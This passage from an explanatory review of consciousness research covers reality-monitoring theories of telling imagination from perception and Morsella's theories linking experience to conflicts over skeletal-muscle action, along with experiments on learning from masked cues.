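Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's result may have been a fluke of a small sample. Alternatively, people in 1910 rarely saw projected pictures, so they may have needed stronger evidence to conclude that one was there. David Hume proposed in 1739 that people take vivid appearances to be real and faint ones to be imaginary. The 2026 review *Imagery* argues that vividness cannot be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects.

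Brain scans show where this comparison might take place. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's judgements depended on the combined strength of activity from seeing and imagining in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain. Variations in this activity predicted when people would confuse seeing with imagining. The activity also interacted with a frontal network that represented the yes-or-no judgement. In a commentary on the study, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, Nakamura and Lau (2025) describe higher brain regions as monitoring the fusiform signals. Lau's own theory predicts such an arrangement.

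Even supporters of monitoring disagree about what the monitor tracks. Lau's theory proposes a dedicated reality signal, while Fleming's version relies mainly on vividness. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) are part of an adversarial collaboration to test the two theories. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, they reanalysed two sets of brain scans to find areas whose activity differs between seeing and imagining an object, whatever the object is. Their candidates are in the upper middle part of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the left visual cortex. They have not yet tested whether any of these areas carries a reality signal independent of vividness.

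### Experiences that do not seem real

All of these experiments measured whether people judged something to be real, not whether they experienced it. People who said the grating was imagined still rated its vividness above the bottom of the scale, so many of them presumably experienced something. If so, the threshold for seeming real cannot also be the threshold for being conscious. Vivid daydreams raise the same objection, because if content becomes conscious when the brain judges it to be real, people should not consciously experience things they take to be imaginary.

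Defenders have two main replies. One is that the monitor classifies a signal as coming from the outside world, imagination or noise. Dijkstra and colleagues describe Lau's theory this way, and one of Michel's examples of a verdict is that a signal is internally generated. If a signal can become conscious when it is classified as either world or imagination, daydreams are no longer a problem. But the signal then becomes conscious because the monitor has distinguished it from noise, whether or not it comes from the world.

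The other reply is that the monitor initially classifies conscious imagery as real, but the person's other knowledge immediately corrects this. This keeps the link between experience and apparent reality, and it fits the finding that vivid imagery makes people more likely to report that a grating is really there. It is less plausible for people who have extremely vivid imagery and never seem to mistake it for anything else.

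Lucid dreams raise a different difficulty. The dreamer knows that the beach is not real, but it still looks real. Michel's theory allows for this. The monitor would classify the beach as real, which would incline the dreamer to believe that it is, but the dreamer could resist that inclination by reasoning that it is not.

Dijkstra and colleagues consider this possibility, in which one automatic process in the frontal cortex determines what feels real and a more deliberate one determines what a person believes. They also consider a second, in which the sensory areas alone determine how real something feels and the monitor affects only beliefs. Monitoring would then be useful but would not explain experience. Early studies have found that the front of the prefrontal cortex is involved in lucid dreams but not in ordinary ones, although both feel more real than waking imagination. This slightly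 favours the second possibility, but there have been few such studies. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest examining whether lucid dreams and hallucinations that people recognise as hallucinations involve changes in the frontal monitoring system or only unusually strong activity in sensory areas.

People's confidence is little help in correcting the monitor's mistakes. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that confidence on individual trials did not reveal when people had mistaken imagery for perception. When asked at the end of the experiment, though, people showed some awareness that their imagery had affected their answers in general.

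A more basic objection is that the brain could use the verdict without anyone feeling it. Michel and Fleming propose that conscious vision evolved with reality monitoring when vertebrates moved onto land and could see far enough ahead to plan. Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, reply that reality monitoring and planning can happen without consciousness, which might leave consciousness with no effects. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that reality monitoring probably evolved well before the move to land.

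A higher-order theorist can reply to Herzog and Doerig that consciously seeing a dot consists in being aware of seeing it, and that the monitor provides this awareness. The monitor's verdict would then need no further feeling added to it. But this reply assumes that representing one's own perception is enough for experience, which critics of the theory deny.

Michel concedes that monitoring alone explains which states are conscious but not why they feel as they do, so he adds quality space theory. He imagines a robot that monitors its colour sensors and judges, from how they respond, whether yellow is more like pink or more like blue. If the monitor classified a signal as red, the robot would be inclined to believe that something red was there even when it knew otherwise. According to Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, Lau argues that this kind of account addresses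 the hard problem "better than prominent alternative views". It explains why the robot would judge some colours more alike than others, but Lau accepts that people's intuitions differ about whether the robot would experience any of them.

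## Does experience exist to settle conflicts over what the body does?

Even when we know that a signal comes from the world, we still have to decide what to do about it. Morsella thinks experience evolved to deal with conflicts over what the body should do, such as whether to drop a hot dish. He calls his 2005 theory supramodular interaction theory because it is about how systems larger than modules interact.

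### Conflicts people feel and conflicts they don't

Morsella starts by comparing conflicts like this with conflicts in perception that go unnoticed. A swimmer trapped under ice feels both an urge to breathe in and an urge not to, since either inhaling water or continuing to hold their breath could be fatal. But someone who stops spinning and sees the room keep turning does not feel the interaction between sight and the balance organs that produces the effect.

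When the senses conflict, as at the ventriloquist's show, people are aware only of the outcome. The swimmer, however, feels both the urge to breathe and the urge not to, but is unaware of whatever decides between them and learns the outcome only by breathing or not breathing. Morsella infers that experience belongs to a middle stage, after the brain has interpreted sensory information and possibly before it has selected an action.

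Felt conflicts also differ from ordinary dilemmas. Someone who chooses a holiday in Granada over one in Hawaii can forget about Hawaii. But someone who decides to run across hot sand to reach water can't forget about the burning, and neither can the person carrying the dish.

Morsella is comparing perceptual conflicts that the brain has already resolved with conflicts over action that are still going on. People do experience some disagreements between the senses when the brain has not merged the signals. In the experiments on causal inference, people often reported two sources when a light and a sound were far apart, and anyone watching a badly dubbed film notices that the lips and the voice disagree. Even so, the viewer only perceives a mismatch in the film, whereas the swimmer feels pushed in two directions at once.

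### Systems with different concerns

Morsella explains the difference by what the conflicting processes are for. Sight and hearing both help establish what happened and where at the ventriloquist's show, and what the speaker said in the McGurk effect. Morsella thinks information from different senses can combine unconsciously when it serves a single concern, as it does in both cases. The carrier's two inclinations serve different concerns, avoiding a burn and keeping the food.

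He therefore groups modules into larger response systems, defined by their concerns rather than by the sense organs that supply them. Modules within one response system can combine their results unconsciously. Two response systems can use similar information for different purposes. The amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear, uses information from several senses to assess danger, while other areas use similar information to identify what is there.

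One response system, the instrumental system, deals with how to act. Morsella bases this idea on the psychologist Dalbir Bindra's work. The system guides reaching, grasping and finding a way through a room, and predicts the result of each movement. It works in much the same way whatever the person wants. People would pick up a candy cane with roughly the same movements whether hungry or full, and whether they thought it was sugar or plastic.

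Morsella uses ideomotor theory, a nineteenth-century idea popularized by William James, to explain how an intention becomes a movement. According to this theory, imagining the effect of a movement tends to produce the movement unless something prevents it. Someone about to press a button imagines the button pressed, without knowing which muscle fibres will contract. The instrumental system has the most immediate control over the muscles, so a person can lift an arm just by deciding to, but can't stop being hungry that way.

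The other response systems are incentive systems, which deal with whether to act. Morsella lists nine basic kinds.

| Concern | Some movements the system can press for |
|---|---|
| Air | Inhaling, gagging, yawning |
| Avoiding tissue damage | Pulling away, blinking, sneezing, scratching |
| Water and food (two kinds) | Licking, chewing, swallowing |
| Elimination (three kinds) | Urinating, defecating, vomiting |
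| Temperature | Moving away from uncomfortable heat or cold |
| Sleep | Closing the eyes, letting the body go slack |

These systems are inflexible. A hungry person can want food that they know is poisoned, and an injury hurts even when there is no way to prevent it. This inflexibility can also protect people. People born unable to feel pain can sense touch and temperature normally, but they have no pain to restrain them from harming themselves, and the condition can be fatal.

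Morsella's central claim is that the outputs of different response systems can jointly influence an action only if they meet in experience. Suppose a starving person finds food under a heavy slab of ice. A sensible action has to reflect three systems: the food system, which makes them care about the food; the instrumental system, which lets them know how to move the ice; and the system for avoiding tissue damage, which makes them care what lifting it does to their back.

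Each system can act alone without experience. For example, a person's hand can jerk back from a hot stove before the person is aware of anything. According to Morsella, experience becomes necessary when the person has some reason to keep touching the stove.

The theory covers conflicts between needs as well as conflicts between plans. When a thirsty person drinks painfully cold water, for example, two incentive systems conflict. Morsella is interested in such conflicts because they are also conflicts over movement. He suggests that parts of the brain with different evolutionary origins came to prompt different actions, but the body could usually carry out only one or a few at a time.

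### The skeletal-muscle principle

This still leaves open which of the body's systems count as response systems. The heart and kidneys also have different jobs, and in some forms of heart failure they conflict fatally without the person being aware of it. Morsella's answer depends on skeletal muscle, which moves the limbs and jaw and is the only kind of muscle people can control directly. The gut, blood vessels and iris contain smooth muscle, and the heart has its own kind.

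Under Morsella's principle of parallel responses into skeletal muscle (PRISM), a process is conscious if its tendencies could conflict with other systems' plans for skeletal muscle. This does not imply that every movement of a skeletal muscle is conscious, because the principle applies only where separate systems could compete to control the movement.

The pupil fits the principle because smooth muscle changes its size. Morsella imagines a laboratory where people can get food only by stopping their pupils from reacting to light. He suspects they still would not feel the pupil's tendency to widen or narrow. In his view, evolution fixed which processes reach experience, and our ancestors apparently never had to control their pupils to get food.

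People are conscious of digestion mainly at its two ends. They feel themselves chewing, and they feel the need to empty the bladder or bowels, a need they can resist with skeletal muscles. They do not feel the waves of smooth-muscle contraction that move food through the gut.

Breathing uses both smooth muscle, which widens the airways unnoticed, and skeletal muscle, which makes up the diaphragm. The diaphragm works automatically during sleep and for most of the day, but people can also hold their breath, and the urge to inhale then becomes hard to ignore. They can hold it only while they are conscious, so nobody can suffocate themselves this way. Swallowing can also be either a reflex or a deliberate act, and the reflex seems to involve fewer brain areas.

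The principle sorts these cases better than complexity or control does. Stomach cramps are harder for it to explain, because people feel them even though the contracting muscle is smooth. Morsella could reply that the pain comes from the system for avoiding tissue damage and affects whether the person eats, bends over or lies down. But then whether people feel something would depend on whether the information could bear on a skeletal movement, not on which muscle is contracting.

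Almost any information about the body could be relevant to how we move. High blood pressure might be a good reason to rest, but people generally don't feel it. Morsella could say that blood pressure did not need to compete with hunger or fear for control of our ancestors' movements. But without independent evidence for that history, the main reason to believe it is that people don't feel their blood pressure, which is the fact it was supposed to explain.

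### Experience when nothing conflicts

People remain conscious even when they have no conflicting urges. Morsella explains this by what he calls chronic engagement, meaning that the response systems affect experience all the time, whether or not they disagree. Someone carrying a lukewarm dish still feels its temperature, and someone who has just eaten feels full.

If experience switched on only during conflicts, the brain would need another mechanism to decide when to switch it on. The ball-return machine at a bowling alley runs continuously for a similar reason, and the kidneys filter blood however clean it is. Morsella also compares experience to a senate whose members always attend, even when they have nothing to debate.

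Morsella accounts for colours this way. Seeing yellow helps someone picking ripe fruit, though it may do little for someone gazing at the sun. Films and novels need a further explanation, because the audience will not act on the events. Films did not exist for most of human history, and Morsella suggests that a horror film works because the systems that respond to an attacker cannot take into account that the attacker is not real.

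Chronic engagement is plausibly efficient, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an experience with no bearing on current action no longer counts against it. It also implies that the air system affects experience all the time, so people should always have some feeling connected with the need for air, but most notice nothing until they are short of breath. Morsella would have to say that the feeling is usually too faint to notice.

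### Passive frame theory

Eleven years later, Morsella and four colleagues put forward a revised account, called passive frame theory, in *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system* (Morsella et al., 2016). They illustrate it with an imaginary animal resting in a warm cave. For hours the animal can see the opening but doesn't respond to it. Then it smells smoke and leaves, though hesitantly because it is still inclined to stay in the warmth. The opening looks the same as before, but the animal responds to it differently because the smell of smoke is now also part of its experience.

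In the theory, unconscious processes produce the sight of the opening, the warmth, the smell and the urge to leave. Together, these make up the "conscious field", everything the animal is conscious of at that moment. The unconscious mechanisms that control skeletal muscle then respond to the whole field, and each conscious content "frames" the response to the others. If the contents favour incompatible actions, the outcome depends on the systems in conflict, not on anything experience does. The process then starts again with an updated field.

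In passive frame theory, experience is passive because it does not remember, reason or choose. Unconscious processes do all of these things, and only some of their results become conscious. Conscious contents can't directly change one another either. In this account, unconscious processes produce each conscious thought, although people tend to think that one leads to the next.

In 2005, Morsella held that the outputs of response systems interact in experience. The later theory is substantially different. It holds that experience only presents the outputs together, and that anything that could be called arbitration happens afterwards, in the mechanisms that control the muscles. Earl had likewise argued that consciousness supplies information to an unconscious mechanism that makes the decisions.

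The new theory also differs from Baars's global workspace in that conscious contents reach only the systems that control skeletal muscle and do not go back to the processes that interpret what the senses register. The muscle-control systems have to weigh very different things against each other. In *Passive frame theory*, their reply to commentaries on the theory, Morsella, Godwin and colleagues give the example of a hungry Catholic who wants steak on Good Friday. They infer that even a religious rule must take a form that can compete with hunger or a smell.

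Basso, in a commentary published alongside Morsella et al., doubts that conscious contents have no effect on each other. He offers a figure that looks like five separate line segments until the viewer turns their head and sees the letters E and F. After that, he says, the viewer can no longer see mere segments. Morsella and colleagues accept that past experience affects what people perceive, but they place its influence in the unconscious processes that produce the percept. Both views predict that the figure will look different once the viewer has recognised the letters, so it cannot show which view is correct.

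Dux, another commentator in the same issue, argues that seeing something depends on attention, which takes effort, so consciousness can't be entirely passive. Morsella and colleagues reply that "attention" has several meanings and that someone would have to explain why noticing nausea or a gas leak requires it. The effort might also be part of the unconscious processes that select what becomes conscious, in which case experience itself could still be passive.

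In 2013, Godwin and colleagues proposed that only the instrumental system uses experience. The 2016 version of the theory extends this to the whole system that controls skeletal muscle. It also allows unconscious processes to do more than Morsella allowed in 2005, when he said that any unconscious communication between response systems would refute his theory. These changes make the theory easier to defend, but they also make it less clear what would count against it.

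### Does experience need a conflict?

Massaro and Rowe (2016), in *Locating consciousness*, find the link between consciousness and conflict promising. But they see little evidence that consciousness is especially valuable in resolving conflicts, and they point out that the theory does not limit consciousness to conflicts. De Vries and Ward, in their commentary on Morsella et al., raise the related difficulty that people see a rich scene whenever their eyes are open, and that this scene offers a huge number of possible actions, most of which they will never take.

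Morsella and colleagues reply that something can become conscious without being part of any conflict. They think experience lets several contents influence an action together, and that this matters most when the contents conflict. For instance, someone who breathes faster to earn a reward combines two influences on their breathing without suppressing either. This answers the objection, but it makes settling conflicts only one use of a more general function. It also makes the original argument less direct, since that argument depended on comparing conflicts people feel with conflicts they don't.

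In another commentary, Ayars asks what counts as integration. Seeing an object prepares the hand to grasp it, yet people don't constantly feel urges to grab things, so the brain may often suppress such preparations unconsciously. Morsella and colleagues reply that integration, in their sense, requires at least two plans for the same muscles, each strong enough to produce a movement by itself. The urge to drop a burning dish is strong enough to qualify, but the idea of holding a cup may not be. To use this distinction in an experiment, researchers would need to measure a plan's strength without relying on whether the person feels an urge.

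D'Souza and Bremner, also commenting on the theory, note that newborn babies suck in shorter bursts on salty liquid than on distilled water. Taste therefore modifies a movement that touch sets off, which seems to make newborns conscious by the theory's standard. But this effect is limited, and babies have been poisoned by feeds that adults mistakenly made too salty.

Morsella and colleagues welcome the example but think it is too early to apply their theory to infants or other animals. They say that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in different species, and sometimes within one species. The same caution applies to their own argument, because if more than one mechanism can combine two influences on a movement, an adult's having combined them does not show that experience was involved.

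### Does experience integrate anything?

Mudrik (2016), in *The primary (dis)function of consciousness*, argues that the theory shows more about what consciousness is not for than what it is for, and that it leads to the claim that consciousness does not integrate. In the theory, sights and sounds combine before they become conscious, conscious contents do not affect one another, and the choice of action comes later.

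According to the reply, integration is the joint effect of conscious contents on the muscles. The systems that control movement must respond to the conscious field as a whole, so their response doesn't depend on whether the field is really a unity or a collection of parts. In that sense, experience makes integration possible by presenting everything together. But those systems do the combining, and the theory has to show that they need experience and not just information from several sources at once.

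Mudrik also questioned how far perception is open to consciousness. Morsella and colleagues reply that the brain unconsciously settles conflicts like the one in the McGurk effect. Once the resulting syllable is conscious, they say, nothing else in the conscious field can modify it.

The experiments on hidden faces complicate this example, because the effect disappeared when people could not see the speaker's lips. If consciously seeing the lips caused the change, a conscious content would be influencing perception, which passive frame theory rules out. But the theory's supporters can attribute the loss of the effect to the weakened visual signal.

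### Do conscious contents affect only skeletal muscle?

Several commentators thought the theory was too restrictive. Keller mentioned salivation, and Seth recommended including effects on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, the gut and other organs. A frightening sight can make the heart race, for example, which looks like conscious content affecting something other than skeletal muscle.

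Morsella and colleagues keep the restriction partly because it makes the theory easier to refute. They suggest that effects on the organs may come from the unconscious signals that give rise to an experience rather than from the experience itself. People can also influence salivation indirectly, but they can't control it directly, as they can a finger. As the theory predicts, they don't notice conflicts over salivation.

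If the unconscious signals behind a frightening sight can speed up the heart without help from the experience, the signals behind a burn might control the hands in the same way. To defend the theory, Morsella and colleagues need evidence that experience affects the hands in a way that it does not affect the heart.

### Explaining consciousness or sorting cases?

Prinz asked whether passive frame theory identifies a function of consciousness at all. Morsella and colleagues agree that a list of which muscles people can consciously control would not be an explanation. They draw an analogy with amylase, an enzyme in saliva. Someone might know exactly when the mouth releases amylase without knowing that it digests starch. But they say their theory does identify a function, because it implies that several systems could not jointly control the muscles without consciousness.

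By itself, the skeletal-muscle principle only classifies cases. The claim that joint control fails without experience would explain more, but it is much harder to check. A chemist can mix amylase with starch in a dish and watch what happens, as the reply acknowledges, but there is no comparable test for experience.

Even the sorting may partly reflect how researchers find out what people experience. They usually ask, and people answer by speaking or pressing a button, both of which use skeletal muscle. Any process that a person can report must therefore be able to influence skeletal muscle, whether or not experience evolved to control it. Block distinguishes experience from access, and the principle may describe which information is accessible for speech and action. Experience without access could then be an exception that the evidence would miss.

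The theory's account of thoughts has the same problem. Morsella and colleagues treat a thought as one more content that can affect what a person does. For instance, a driver who can't quite recall important information may pull over to concentrate. This works well for practical thoughts, but any thought a person can put into words can affect what they say, so it is hard to think of one that the principle would exclude.

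Another difficulty is that the theory does not explain why yellow looks the way it does. It may explain why information about a fruit's colour becomes conscious, since colour bears on whether to pick the fruit. The systems that control movement need to tell yellow from green, but a code that felt like nothing could presumably do that too.

People who are paralysed remain conscious although they can't move, which might seem to refute the principle. Morsella and colleagues reply by comparing them to a car whose navigation system still works after the transmission has failed. Dreams provide some support for this answer, because the brain goes on producing experiences connected with movement while the muscles don't respond. It normally blocks movement during dreams only at a late stage, often in the spinal cord, and when the block fails, people act out their dreams. To test the theory, researchers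 would have to make a person unaware of an urge while leaving the muscles working, and see whether the person could still hold it back.

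## Can conflicts over action be settled without awareness?

It is much easier to hide a picture from people than to hide their own hunger or pain, so most researchers who study action without awareness have hidden a cue, such as a symbol that shows whether pressing a button will win or lose money. According to Morsella's theory, the systems for wanting things and the system for getting them can guide the muscles together only through conscious experience. If so, a cue that people don't consciously perceive should do little to help them decide what to do for a reward.

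### What the theory rules out

Morsella made unusually specific predictions in 2005. He argued that nobody can perform an act for a reward without conscious experience. Someone might tug a joystick absent-mindedly, because joysticks prompt that action, but the prospect of a reward would not change how often they tugged it. He also predicted that nobody could unconsciously learn to press a lever to get food or avoid a shock. He allowed that simpler learning might happen unconsciously, as when a signal that regularly comes before something unpleasant starts to provoke a reaction by itself.

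Morsella also predicted that nobody can unconsciously put up with harm for the sake of something else. Words such as "resist" or "endure", flashed too briefly to see, should not make people bear cold water or loud noise longer than usual, or help a hungry person refuse food already in their mouth. He listed more than twenty such impulses, including blinking, scratching and swallowing, and said that a single case of unconsciously suppressing one of them would refute the theory.

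It is less clear how much of the process has to be unconscious for a test to count. In nearly all the experiments, people know that they are playing for money, want to win it and consciously decide what to do. They are unaware only of the cue. Even if hidden cues did affect their choices, a defender could still say that the desire and the action had been brought together in consciousness.

### Learning from symbols that people don't see

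*Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) reported a result that seems to contradict the first prediction. Each of twenty people lay in a scanner while abstract symbols appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between masks made of scrambled symbols. After each symbol, they chose between a safe response, which won nothing, and a risky one, which won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and made no difference after a third. The researchers told them to follow their intuition.

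On average, people won about £7.50. Judging from the reported winnings, they took the risk on about 24 of 40 trials with the winning symbol and 17 of 40 with the losing one. By the end they were choosing correctly 63% of the time. When they were later shown the symbols openly, they did not recognise any, but they liked the winning ones better than the losing ones.

The researchers modelled this learning with a simple rule, in which each outcome changes the value of the symbol that came before it:

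new value = old value + r × (outcome − old value)

Here r is the learning rate. If r is 0.2 and a symbol's value starts at 0, two wins of £1 raise the value to 0.20 and then to 0.36. The higher a symbol's value, the more likely the model is to take the risk. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from rewards, followed the values the model calculated. The rule does not require anyone to know how the game works, which is one reason to think it could operate unconsciously.

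To check awareness, the researchers showed people two masked symbols in succession and asked whether the symbols looked different. People were right 48% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols. Both had won unusually large amounts, so seeing even part of the symbols seems to have helped a lot.

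In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) also found that people learned from hidden cues, but only when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared. They learned nothing if something briefly drew their attention elsewhere.

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, added visual noise to masked pictures of objects to adjust visibility finely for each of 29 people. They ran the task at four levels of visibility and separately measured how well people could identify the pictures at each level. They then fitted a straight line relating learning to identification, and used its height at zero identification to estimate how much people would learn from a picture they could not identify. They found no evidence of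 learning at that point, even though they had raised the stakes from €0.20 to €1 for the hardest pictures to keep people trying.

In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) first tried a more sensitive version of Pessiglione's task. In a second experiment, they showed a symbol to one eye and hid it by showing changing patterns to the other, so the symbol could stay on display while the person responded and received the outcome. They also replaced money with a reward that people don't have to learn to enjoy. Neither experiment produced learning, and both sets of results supported its absence rather than being inconclusive.

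The same group had already planned a registered replication, in which a journal reviews the design before the results are known. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (*Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, 2020) proposed to repeat the original experiment closely and to run an improved version only if the first attempt succeeded. The results were published in 2023, and FORRT's public record of replications lists the outcome as a failure in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

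One likely reason for the disagreement is that masks work better on some trials than on others. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022), people judged after every choice whether the symbol had been symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in their answer. The researchers counted them as aware of the symbol if they were right and had at least a hunch, which happened on about 17% of trials. The researchers removed those trials, along with anyone who had been aware on more than a quarter of trials, and found no learning in the remaining 27 people.

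Occasional glimpses of the symbols could produce an effect as large as the original one. Someone who saw the symbol on 17% of trials, always chose correctly on those and guessed on the rest would be right about 58% of the time (0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.5). Pessiglione's participants were right on about 59% of the trials with a winning or losing symbol. They probably glimpsed the symbols less often than that, since they could not tell them apart in the later test, but that test could not measure what they had seen on any particular trial.

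| Study | People analysed | Awareness check | Learning without awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) | 20 | Same-or-different test after learning | Yes |
| Reber and colleagues (2018) | 29 | Identification test after learning, at each level of visibility | No |
| Skora and colleagues (2022) | 27 | Judgement and confidence on every trial | No |

Most of the failures come from one overlapping group of researchers, but Reber's team worked independently. Together, the later studies make it doubtful that people can learn this way from symbols they do not consciously perceive.

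A different kind of experiment may still provide a counterexample. In *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* (Cortese, Lau and Kawato, 2020), the best choice depended on a pattern of activity in the person's own brain, which a computer read from a scanner in real time. People learned to choose better without knowing what the pattern was. But it is hard to say what was missing from their experience, because nobody ordinarily experiences patterns of brain activity as such, and the participants may have been conscious of something that accompanied the pattern.

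### Acting on symbols that people already know

People might need conscious experience to learn a response but not to use it afterwards. In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) had people learn which of two visible symbols to approach and which to avoid, then masked the symbols and asked them to continue the task.

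The researchers scored how well people's choices distinguished the two symbols, on a scale where 0 means not at all. The average was 2.90 when the symbols were visible and −0.26 when they were masked. Conscious practice made no difference here, although in the earlier experiment it had apparently allowed people to compare hidden digits without perceiving them.

Seventy trials may have been too few to form a habit. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, gave people 400 practice trials in which they took or passed up ice creams depending on which symbol appeared. They then changed which ice creams were worth having, so the habitual response was sometimes wrong. When the 75 people in the analysis could see the symbols, they made more mistakes if the correct response went against their habit. When the researchers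 masked the symbols, people responded neither correctly nor habitually.

This makes it harder to use the failures of learning as support for Morsella, who expects that people can perform a painless act unconsciously once they have learned it, because the act does not require two response systems to communicate. If a masked symbol cannot trigger even a habit, the mask may be blocking too much of the signal. People would then fail to learn about rewards because too little information about the symbol gets through, regardless of what conscious experience contributes to learning.

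The heart recordings in the 2022 experiment support the same conclusion. The heart normally slows more after an outcome that reveals a mistake than after a good one. Skora and colleagues found this difference on trials where people were aware of the symbol but did not detect it on the others. This suggests that people had not learned what the hidden symbols were worth, and so the problem arose before any decision about movement.

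However, people apparently learned to associate hidden names with hidden professions in experiments where Scott's team used similar masks. Skora and colleagues suggest that the brain can link two signals without awareness, but that choosing an action also involves retrieving a value from memory and coordinating distant brain areas, which may require conscious access. This explanation would fit global workspace theory at least as well as Morsella's, since it doesn't specifically involve separate needs competing for the muscles.

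### Working harder for a hidden reward

Hidden signals seem better at changing how hard people try than at changing which action they take. In an experiment that Pessiglione and others published in 2007, people squeezed a handgrip for money, knowing that a stronger squeeze would win more. Before each squeeze they saw a picture of the coin at stake, either a pound or a penny. Even when the picture appeared too briefly for them to say which coin it was, they squeezed harder for the pound.

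*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on pain in fish, describes several related findings. Ziauddeen and colleagues got a similar result with hidden pictures of more and less desirable foods. Zedelius and colleagues found that people remembered words better when a hidden picture promised more money. In another experiment, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. It is somewhat reassuring that these experiments extend the original one to other rewards and tasks, but none of them repeats it exactly.

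The experiment with food comes closest to what Morsella said was impossible. Food is one of the basic needs in his theory, and its value apparently affected a deliberate hand movement even though the picture of it was hidden. However, as *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* points out, the researchers in such experiments had told people what to do and why. Nobody knows whether people would have learned to squeeze harder from the rewards alone.

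Morsella can reply to this. He accepts that hidden words and pictures can strengthen an action someone is already inclined to perform, such as eating popcorn when hungry, but he thinks they can't make one system restrain another. The effort experiments do suggest that unconscious incentives work indiscriminately. Hidden high-value coins can improve performance on a memory task even when people have no chance of winning them, whereas visible ones help only when winning is possible. The hidden coin seems to raise effort without being combined with the knowledge that the effort is pointless.

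Muscle fatigue provides a more direct test, since Morsella counts it among the things that the system for avoiding tissue damage resists. *Unconscious goal pursuit strengthens voluntary force during sustained maximal effort* reports an experiment that paired flashed, masked Japanese verbs such as "to strive" and "to struggle" with positive adjectives such as "fantastic", which served as a reward. The pairing increased the force that people produced while exerting themselves as hard as they could. This looks like the "endure" experiment that Morsella expected to fail.

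This experiment is not quite the same, because the participants were already consciously trying to keep up their force. The hidden words may have made their muscles respond more strongly without making them more willing to tolerate the discomfort. It is also not certain that they were unaware of the words. The researchers checked that the words were invisible by testing 44 other people, who were right 50.09% of the time. That is good evidence about the average person, but not about the participants in the main experiment.

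### Hidden signals to stop

If people can unconsciously hold back a movement, they might also be able to settle a conflict unconsciously. Simon van Gaal and colleagues asked people to respond quickly to a signal unless a stop signal appeared. According to Skora and colleagues, masked stop signals slowed people's responses, and sometimes people did not respond at all. The masked signals also activated parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in stopping an action.

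Reber and colleagues list unconscious inhibition among the topics on which experiments conflict. Skora's participants showed no tendency to hold back from masked symbols that they had learned to avoid. She and her colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differed from van Gaal's. His experiments mixed hidden stop signals with visible ones, and the visible ones may have kept people ready to stop. His participants also only had to cancel a response they were about to make, whereas hers had to choose between approaching and avoiding every time.

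Morsella could keep his theory even if masked signals reliably stop people from acting. He had already rejected the idea that consciousness exists to inhibit action, because the brain inhibits so much unconsciously. His claim is about conflicts between response systems, and he allows processes within one system to interact without experience. Pressing a button and not pressing it in a laboratory task both belong to the same system, the instrumental one.

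This defence is reasonable, but it works only if we can say in advance which tendencies belong to which system. The button press is easy to classify, because nobody needs to press a button to breathe or avoid injury. A better test would use an impulse from Morsella's list. Researchers could train people to resist blinking at a puff of air when they see a signal, then mask the signal. If people still blinked less, that would be much clearer evidence against his view than a cancelled button press is.

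### Rating the feeling of conflict

Morsella and his colleagues have taken a different approach by asking people what conflict feels like. In studies published in 2009, they first taught people to notice the feeling of interference that comes with difficult laboratory tasks. People then kept still while holding in mind two intentions that were either compatible or incompatible, such as intending to point left and right with the same finger. They reported a stronger feeling of conflict when the intentions were incompatible.

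The researchers compared these conflicts with ones that do not involve competing movements. Conflicts within perception or involving smooth muscle did not produce the same change in experience. The researchers also used the Stroop task, in which people name a word's ink colour. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, people tend to feel an urge to say "red" and can rate how strong it is.

These ratings replace Morsella's examples, such as the hot dish and the swimmer under the ice, with comparisons that other researchers can repeat. They also show that people can feel a conflict between plans without carrying out either, which supports his view that the feeling comes before the final control of the muscles.

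But the ratings can't show that the feeling settles the conflict. People know that they can't point left and right at once, so they may rate the incompatible intentions higher partly because they expect them to feel worse. Everyone in these studies was also conscious of the conflict, so we can't compare them with people who had the same two intentions and felt nothing. The ratings would be the same if the feeling only reflected how hard the brain was working.

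Morsella suggested in 2005 that researchers could one day make that comparison by using magnetic pulses to briefly switch off the brain areas responsible for experience, then testing whether people could still act for a reward or resist an impulse. Researchers would need to know which areas those are, and the contest between workspace theory and integrated information theory did not settle that. The pulses would also have to remove the experience without otherwise disrupting the movement.

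### Blindsight and the monkey Helen

Morsella argues that people with blindsight, which results from brain damage, can find their way through a space but do not behave purposefully. He says they cannot seek food when hungry or water when thirsty. He presents this as a consequence of his theory, because seeking food takes two response systems working together. He does not describe any experiment with hungry patients.

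The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had already studied an animal that seems to contradict it. Surgeons had removed almost all of the primary visual cortex from Helen, a rhesus monkey. She seemed blind at first, but Humphrey spent years playing with her and taking her for walks on a lead, and she slowly began to use her eyes again. Eventually she could run around a room full of obstacles and pick up small pieces of food from the floor. She never regained the ability to recognise things by sight, and when frightened she blundered about as if blind again.

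Humphrey thought Helen guided her movements by sight without having visual sensations, and he later made cases like hers central to his theory of sensation. If he was right, Helen was hungry and found food using visual information she did not experience. Morsella's claim that blindsight rules out purposeful seeking would then be wrong, at least for monkeys.

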